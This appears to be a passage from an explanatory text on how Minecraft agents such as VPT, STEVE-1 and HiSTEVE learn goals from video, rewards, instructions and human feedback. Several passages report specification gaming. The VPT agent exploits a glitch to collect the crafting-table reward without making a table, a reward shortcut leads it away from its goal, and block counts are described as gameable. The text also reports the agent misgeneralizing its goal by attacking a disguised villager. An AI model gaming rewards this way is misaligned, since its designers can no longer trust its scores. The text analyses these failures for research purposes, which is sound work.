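It may take an unusual situation to show what a policy has learned about a goal. Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT, like many image-recognition models, might rely on incidental features to identify objects. They first looked for villagers, the game's human-like characters, standing under tree leaves. The agent sometimes attacked them, but it stopped attacking after they ran away.

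The researchers then replaced an oak tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes, and used invisible blocks to keep the villager still. The agent went for this "villager-tree" most of the time. In roughly 30% of episodes, it punched the villager to death, which took around 20 punches.

Seeing something brown and upright under green leaves was evidently enough to make the agent attack. The researchers used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. When the agent was far from a tree, these maps highlighted the leaves more than the trunk, so the leaves may have mattered more at that distance.

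In ordinary play, "hit the thing that gives wood" and "hit the brown thing under the leaves" lead to the same key presses, so both rules fit recordings of people chopping trees equally well. They differ only when something brown under the leaves isn't wood, which is presumably rare in the videos.

Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in an unfamiliar situation an agent competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. But the agent could also have the right goal and misidentify what it sees, just as a person who wanted wood might hit a convincing fake tree.

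The agent's next actions look more like a routine. In one recording, it punched the villager for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above, as it does with a real tree. In another, it opened its inventory after the attack, as it usually does after chopping, although it had collected nothing. These are single episodes, so they are only weak evidence of what the agent learned in general.

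The agent also seems to have been less certain about the villager than about a tree. When it faces a real tree, it often gives the attack button a probability above 99.99%. In a preliminary test, the researchers blocked any attack with a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but got stuck trying to dig down through the grass.

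The experiment can't show that cloning caused the mistake. After training on 70,000 hours of human video, this agent went through more than 230,000 hours of game time in reinforcement learning, where it received rewards for collecting logs. It could have learned the cue from either the video or the rewards. The researchers also studied only one trained model, and they note that a model from another training run might react differently to the same scene. Repeating the test on the original VPT foundation model would help separate the effects of video and reward.

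### Many preferences for the same behaviour

Even a policy that predicted people perfectly would not settle what they prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer preferences by finding a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, under which the observed behaviour makes sense. But many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, as Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). If every outcome has a reward of zero, for instance, any behaviour is optimal.

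Suppose a video shows a player chopping ten trees and then ends. The player may enjoy collecting wood, need it for a house, or want to please an audience that likes long building projects. A longer video might show the player starting a house, which would make the first explanation less likely. It still wouldn't distinguish a player who wants a house from one who wants viewers to watch one being built.

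All of this assumes that people choose the best actions for what they want. If a player carrying diamonds walks into lava, the obvious explanation is a mistake, but that requires some idea of which mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann examined this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions. If π is a person's observed policy, and R is a reward for which π is the best possible policy, then all three of these pairs fit:

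    planner                            reward     resulting policy
    always picks the best policy         R              π
    always picks the worst policy       -R              π
    follows π whatever the reward        0              π

All three explanations predict exactly the same actions, so no amount of video of the same behaviour can rule any of them out. Under the second, people want the opposite of everything they achieve, and under the third, they want nothing.

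Armstrong and Mindermann also show that we can't rule out these two strange explanations by choosing the simplest one. Any correct pair of planner and reward determines π, so the shortest description of π can't be much longer than that of the pair. The third explanation needs only π and a reward of zero, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. A true account of a person would probably be more complicated, because it would have to describe their preferences and their particular weaknesses separately.

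They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about people that can't be learned from observation alone. One response is to make a reasonable assumption and test it. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for teaching robots from a few demonstrations, assumes that each demonstration came from a planner with limited rationality. A foundation model proposes short programs that might explain the person's intent, and a planner helps assess how well each program explains the demonstration. According to the paper, these explanations allow the robot to generalise from as little as one example.

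Most people would want the assumption to exclude a planner that always does the worst thing, and it does. But if people make mistakes that the assumed planner would not, the method may treat those mistakes as preferences.

People constantly make such assumptions about one another, starting in early childhood. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* cites research in which 18-month-old children re-enacted what an adult had intended to do. This is a good reason to think that useful assumptions exist, but it doesn't show that a network trained to predict key presses will acquire them.

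Another response is that a machine rarely needs the one true reward. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decisions. The remaining candidate rewards only need to lead to the same actions wherever the machine will be used. Relying on this is risky because, as in the villager example, two rules can lead to the same actions throughout ordinary play but different ones when a brown-clothed figure is under a tree.

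Some methods avoid the question by assuming that the person wanted whatever happened. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019) trains a robot on recordings of people moving it around freely by remote control. It takes a random stretch of a recording and uses the last observation in it as the goal. This is a sensible way to teach the robot how to reach that state, since the recorded actions did lead there. But the person may not have intended to reach it. Applied to a video game, the same method would treat falling into lava as the player's goal, even if it was an accident.

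### What people choose to publish

Failures can be among the best evidence of what someone wants. A player who misses a jump, climbs back up and tries again is clearly trying to get across. But people choose which parts of their play to publish, and they may well cut the failed attempts.

Suppose players attempt 100 jumps over lava to reach some diamonds, and half succeed. They publish videos of 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, which makes 45 successes and 15 failures. In the published videos, 75% of the jumps succeed.

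This would distort any estimate of the players' preferences. If players know their odds and choose sensibly, someone who jumps with a 50% chance of success must value the diamonds at least as much as what they stand to lose. With a 75% chance, they need only value the diamonds a third as much as what they stand to lose. A researcher relying on the published videos would therefore underestimate how much the jump reveals about how strongly players want diamonds.

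A clone trained on these videos would also have fewer examples of what people do after something goes wrong. When it makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation the videos rarely showed.

The people filmed may also behave differently because they expect an audience. Baker and colleagues list 29 search terms they used to find videos, and about half are for guides, tutorials or other help for beginners. Someone making a tutorial might craft a tool they don't need, just to show the recipe, or stop to admire a view for their subscribers. Even if the IDM labelled all these actions correctly, the labels wouldn't show that they were done for viewers. A policy cloned from them would just learn that players often make that tool at that point.

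Preparing the data removes further evidence of what players want. VPT's filter could keep stretches as short as five seconds, which may show the middle of a task but not its beginning or end. Deleting the null frames also removed pauses, including any hesitation before a risky choice. About 17,000 hours of the video had captions, in which players sometimes said what they were about to do, but the VPT foundation model received only the images.

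The contractors had less control over what OpenAI received. Their recorder uploaded each five-minute clip automatically, so failures and dull stretches stayed in. Their recordings are therefore probably a better guide to how often people fail, but not necessarily to what people enjoy, because these players were paid by the hour and sometimes had a task to complete.

VPT's results don't show how large any of these effects are, since the two sets of footage also looked different. Collecting more videos from the same sites wouldn't remove the bias, because the people filmed would still choose what to upload.

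## How can a goal be added after the imitation?

A policy cloned from thousands of players mixes their goals, so getting it to do one particular job requires a separate goal. For VPT, Baker and colleagues tried supplying one through narrower demonstrations, a reward and written instructions.

### Demonstrators who share a purpose

The simplest approach is to continue cloning on recordings of people who are all doing the same thing. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the VPT foundation model on 3,000 hours of web video showing the first minutes in a new world, and another on 420 hours of recordings in which contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house from dirt, wood and sand. The table shows the increase over the original model.

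| | Early-game web video | House-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New behaviour | none | wooden and stone tools |

The web players had all just started a new world, but they presumably had different plans for it. The contractors all needed building materials quickly, and many of them spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools. Their shared purpose put their actions in a similar order, and the clone learned that order, including steps that the original model never completed in its tests. (The contractors' recordings also had logged actions and the same graphics as the test, so purpose can't take all the credit.)

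The clone doesn't seem to have acquired the goal of building a house. OpenAI saw only occasional, rudimentary shelters. The clone also made about 40 crafting tables an hour (213 times the original model's 0.19), although a house needs only one. One likely reason for the repetition is that the house-building recordings ended within 20 minutes, while the test lasted an hour, so the clone had few examples of what people do later.

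### A reward for every item

In reinforcement learning, the agent plays, receives points, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. Baker and colleagues gave the agent the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes of starting a new world, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. If only the pickaxe earned points, the agent would almost never receive any. The team therefore gave points for each of 15 items, which they chose by working backwards from the pickaxe.

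| Items, with the quantity that earns full points | Points for each item type |
|---|---|
| 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestones, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 |
| 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 |
| 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 |
| 3 diamonds, diamond pickaxe | 8 |

Each log earns an eighth of a point, up to eight logs, so the agent gains nothing by collecting more. One full set is worth 40 points, 24 of them for items that come before diamonds. Extra diamonds and diamond pickaxes keep earning points.

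Even this detailed list can lead the agent away from the goal. The quickest way to earn the cobblestone points is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but the agent then leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a worse mismatch in the VPT project, where the agent exploited a glitch that gave it the crafting-table reward without using up the materials or producing a working table.

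### Keeping the clone's skills

Reinforcement learning can also destroy skills before the agent can use them. The foundation model trained on videos of people smelting iron in furnaces, so it may have some ability to do this. But an agent needs many other items before it can smelt anything. While it is learning to collect logs, the changes to its network may erase what it knew about furnaces.

Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving away from a frozen copy of the cloned policy. The usual form of this penalty has an exact solution when the agent makes just one decision. Let π₀ be the cloned policy, π the new one, R(a) the reward for action a, and β the strength of the penalty:

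    maximise:  sum over a of  π(a) · R(a)  -  β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

    solution:  π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(R(a) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the solution by writing π₀ in terms of π* and substituting it into the first line. The quantity to maximise becomes β · log Z - β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is where the divergence is zero, which is when π equals π*.

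Suppose one action earns a point, every other action earns nothing, and β is 0.2. The reward multiplies the good action's weight by exp(5), or about 148. If the clone chose this action 1% of the time, the new policy chooses it 60% of the time. If the clone chose it once in a million times, the new policy chooses it less than once in 6,000 times. An action that the clone never takes keeps a probability of zero, however large the reward.

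VPT's penalty uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), so the exponential formula doesn't apply exactly. With ρ as the strength of this penalty, and a constant c that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the one-step solution is

    π(a) = ρ · π₀(a) / (c - R(a))

In the same example with ρ at 0.2, the good action ends up at about 80% probability, whether the clone chose it 1% of the time or one time in a million. This version penalises the new policy very heavily for abandoning anything the clone often did, so it is good at preventing forgetting. A rare action can still become the most likely one, but only after the agent has tried it and found that it earns points.

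Both formulas describe a single choice, whereas VPT's agent makes 12,000 choices in a ten-minute episode. The team started with a penalty strength of 0.2 and reduced it slightly after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, to about 0.03. The clone therefore had the most influence early in training, when the agent had the most imitated skill to lose.

### From sticks to diamonds

The main runs took about six days on 80 GPUs, with 56,719 CPUs mostly running the game. The table compares the results from different starting points.

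| Starting point | KL penalty | Points per episode | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | no | almost 0 | a few sticks from breaking leaves |
| VPT foundation model | yes | about 13 | iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | yes | 25 | diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | no | stalled after 100,000 episodes | crafting tables |

The agent that started from the foundation model could get iron ore and a furnace, but it never learned to smelt the ore into an ingot. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. Over 1.4 million episodes, an agent gets about 1,400 chances to learn from something that happens once in 1,000 episodes, but it will probably never encounter something that happens once in ten million.

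The early-game model had shown no new behaviour before reinforcement learning, yet starting reinforcement learning from it nearly doubled the reward. The extra cloning may have made smelting, or a step towards it, more likely but still too rare to appear in the earlier tests.

Without the penalty, the agent collected only the four items the early-game model could already get: logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. This run also used a lower learning rate, because at the usual rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. The team ran each main experiment only once, but the contrast is large and fits their explanation that the agent had forgotten the later skills.

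In a preliminary comparison, the agent that started from the house-building model improved faster at first. After 800,000 episodes, the agent that started from the early-game model overtook it and began to show signs of smelting iron. People building a quick house out of dirt and wood have little reason to smelt iron, so imitating them may have made smelting less likely. If so, training on a narrow set of demonstrations can help with one goal while removing behaviour that a later goal needs.

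Within 10 minutes of play, the best agent did better than people at some stages and worse at others:

| Item | Agent, share of episodes | Contractors, share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Most contractors who found diamonds went on to make a diamond pickaxe, but the agent did so only about one time in eight. The pickaxe needs three diamonds and two sticks, so finding one diamond isn't enough.

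The agent learned much of its starting behaviour from videos that people had posted on the web, and OpenAI's reward determined which parts it kept and improved. It learned to search caves, return to crafting tables it had placed earlier, and burn its old wooden pickaxes as fuel. The researchers rewarded coal and torches because they expected them to help, but the agent rarely burned the coal or placed the torches. The agent could find its own way from one rewarded item to the next, but the researchers chose those items and the final goal.

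### Captions as instructions

Rewards and new demonstrations both require more training for each new job. A policy that follows written instructions would avoid this. Baker and colleagues tried to train one on the 17,000 hours of captioned web video. They split the videos into 30-second pieces, converted the words spoken around each piece into a list of 4,096 numbers, and gave this list to the policy along with the frames.

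They then tested seven sentences, with 1,000 five-minute episodes for each. The agent travelled further after "I'm going to explore" and collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them. But it didn't respond to instructions to pick flowers or hunt. When told to make a wooden pickaxe, it often made a stone one if it had the materials. "I'm going to make a house" had no convincing effect.

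The captions probably had so little influence for two reasons. Players often talk about something other than what they are doing. When they do describe their actions, the frames usually show the same thing, so the policy can ignore the words, as the robot policies did when they kept reaching for the original object whatever the instruction named.

### Turning outcomes into instructions

STEVE-1 avoids the need for captions by treating whatever happened in a recording as the instruction. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, fine-tuned a 248-million-parameter version of VPT in this way:

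1. They collected about 750 hours of play with known actions. Roughly 540 hours came from OpenAI's contractors, and the rest came from VPT models playing the game.
2. They picked moments at random in each recording. MineCLIP, a model trained to match Minecraft videos with their transcripts, converted the 16 frames leading up to each moment into a list of numbers that describes what they show.
3. They used this list as the goal for every frame between the previous chosen moment and this one.
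4. They trained the policy by behavioural cloning to predict each action from the frames so far and the goal.
5. They trained a separate small model to turn written instructions into the kind of list that MineCLIP produces from video.

If a recording shows someone digging up dirt, the policy learns that these actions lead to a scene with freshly dug dirt. The person may have intended something else, as with the robot trained on free play, but this does little harm here because the user will choose the outcome.

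The last step used about 2,000 short clips that people had labelled with instructions, less than half an hour of video in total. The team added 8,000 instructions written by a language model and used MineCLIP to find matching clips. They spent only $60 on computing, not counting the cost of training VPT and MineCLIP or recording the contractors.

Even with these labels, the policy often ignored its goal and did whatever VPT would normally have done. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this with classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation. They removed the goal from a tenth of the training examples, so that the same network could also choose actions without one. During play, they exaggerated the difference between the network's two sets of scores for the possible actions:

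    guided score = (1 + λ) · score with the goal  -  λ · score without the goal

Suppose the policy starts digging 10% of the time without a goal and 20% of the time when instructed to get dirt. The instruction doubles the probability of digging, but the policy still usually does something else. Guidance with λ = 5 raises the probability to 94%.

This is closely related to the formula for the KL penalty. If h is the history of frames and g the goal, Bayes' rule gives

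    guided probability of a  is proportional to  p(a | h) · p(g | h, a)^(1 + λ)

The first factor is how often the policy would take the action without a goal. The second is larger for actions that more often led to the goal in the recordings. It has the same effect as a reward of log p(g | h, a) with β equal to 1/(1 + λ), but guidance requires no further training.

The agent did best with λ between about 5 and 7, when it collected 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt as it did without guidance. It also collected 4.4 times as much wood and 8.1 times as many seeds as OpenAI's caption model, in episodes half as long. Lifshitz and colleagues say the agent could reliably do 12 of their 13 early-game tasks.

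Most of this ability came from VPT. The same network, trained from random weights on the same goals, could collect dirt but couldn't find and chop down trees.

STEVE-1's performance also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. It collected an average of 9.2 pieces of dirt when told to "get dirt", but 26.7 when the instruction repeated the request in several ways. Tasks with more than one stage were harder. The agent almost never succeeded when asked directly for a tower or wooden planks. When the team split each task into stages for it, asking first for the materials and then for the final product, it built a tower 50% of the time and made planks 70% of the time.

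### Adding a planner

Newer agents use another model to break a task into stages. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) pairs an action model with a planner that keeps a record of what the agent has done and chooses the next small task. The action model starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, instead of VPT's network, but it groups keys and mouse movements in a similar way to VPT. Its training begins with facts about Minecraft, moves on to imitating demonstrations, and ends with reinforcement learning.

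STEVE-1 spent a fixed number of steps on each instruction. HiSTEVE has a separate detector that estimates when a task is complete, and the planner's software then checks before moving on. With the same action model, the complete system reached its goals more than twice as often as when it switched tasks after a fixed time. Tang and colleagues report that HiSTEVE scored 85.0% on MineStudio Bench, 20 points above the best rival they compared it with. On the OpenHA benchmark, it averaged 37.4%, only 0.6 points above the best rival. HiSTEVE can make an iron pickaxe from scratch.

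The last stage of training was mainly meant to make the agent more reliable in menus, where a small cursor error can spoil a recipe. It also uses a KL penalty in the direction for which the exponential formula holds, but the full training objective contains other terms.

*JARVIS-VLA* (2025) instead uses a single vision-language model that maps a written instruction and the screen directly to actions. Dreamer 4, from Hafner and colleagues, also receives its current task as an input, and is the most clearly built on VPT's data of these newer agents. None of these systems has to infer what the user wants from unlabelled video. *AceAction-5M* (2026) makes the goals explicit in the data. It records a location and start and end times for each small task, alongside the player's keys and mouse movements.

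### When nobody can write the reward

A program can easily check for a diamond pickaxe, but recognising a beautiful waterfall is much harder to program. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes a contest for tasks like the waterfall, deliberately without reward functions. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 2022 contest, in which teams could use the VPT models.

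The agents had to find a cave, build and "photograph" a waterfall, make an animal pen in a village, and build a house that matched its neighbours without damaging the village. Simple measurements can't capture all of this. For example, people recorded building houses right-clicked about 180 times per session, mostly to place blocks. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) suggest tracking such counts during training but warn against using them as the target. An agent could get a high count by placing blocks anywhere.

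Human judges therefore watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt in each. The organisers collected 3,049 comparisons from 65 people and turned them into ratings similar to those used in chess. A rating of zero is roughly the average for all entries.

| Entry | How it worked | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | played the game | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | VPT, image detectors and written scripts | 0.73 |
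| UniTeam (second) | copied actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | cloning, with tasks split into stages | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | VPT fine-tuned by cloning | -0.32 |
| KAIROS | imitation plus human preferences | -0.36 |
| KABasalt | aimed to learn a reward from human preferences | -0.38 |
| Random agent | random actions | -1.35 |

VPT gave every team an agent that could already explore the world, and Milani and colleagues say that the entries mostly differed in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they behaved. The winning team, GoUp, scripted much of the goal-directed behaviour that VPT lacked. For the house-building task, its scripts used fixed sequences of actions to build pillars, walls and doors. GoUp scored 1.11 on that task, while the other listed teams scored 0.04 or less.

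The voggite team also built knowledge about the tasks into its agent. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024) describes how the agent used certain actions to recognise when a stage had ended. For instance, after pouring out the water for a waterfall, it should climb down and find a good view.

KAIROS tried to learn the purpose from people's judgements instead. People compared videos of the agent, and the team fitted a reward R so that

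    chance that people prefer video A to video B
        = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The agent then learns from this reward as well as from demonstrations, so nobody has to specify in advance what makes a good waterfall.

KAIROS and KABasalt both finished slightly below the cloning baseline, but they had little opportunity to improve on it. The organisers retrained each finalist for at most four days in total for all four tasks, using one older GPU, 12 CPU cores and up to ten hours of human feedback. OpenAI's diamond-pickaxe agent had 80 GPUs, tens of thousands of CPUs and a reward that a program could calculate. The low scores show that learning from preferences was difficult under the contest's limits, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work with as much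 practice as OpenAI's agent had.
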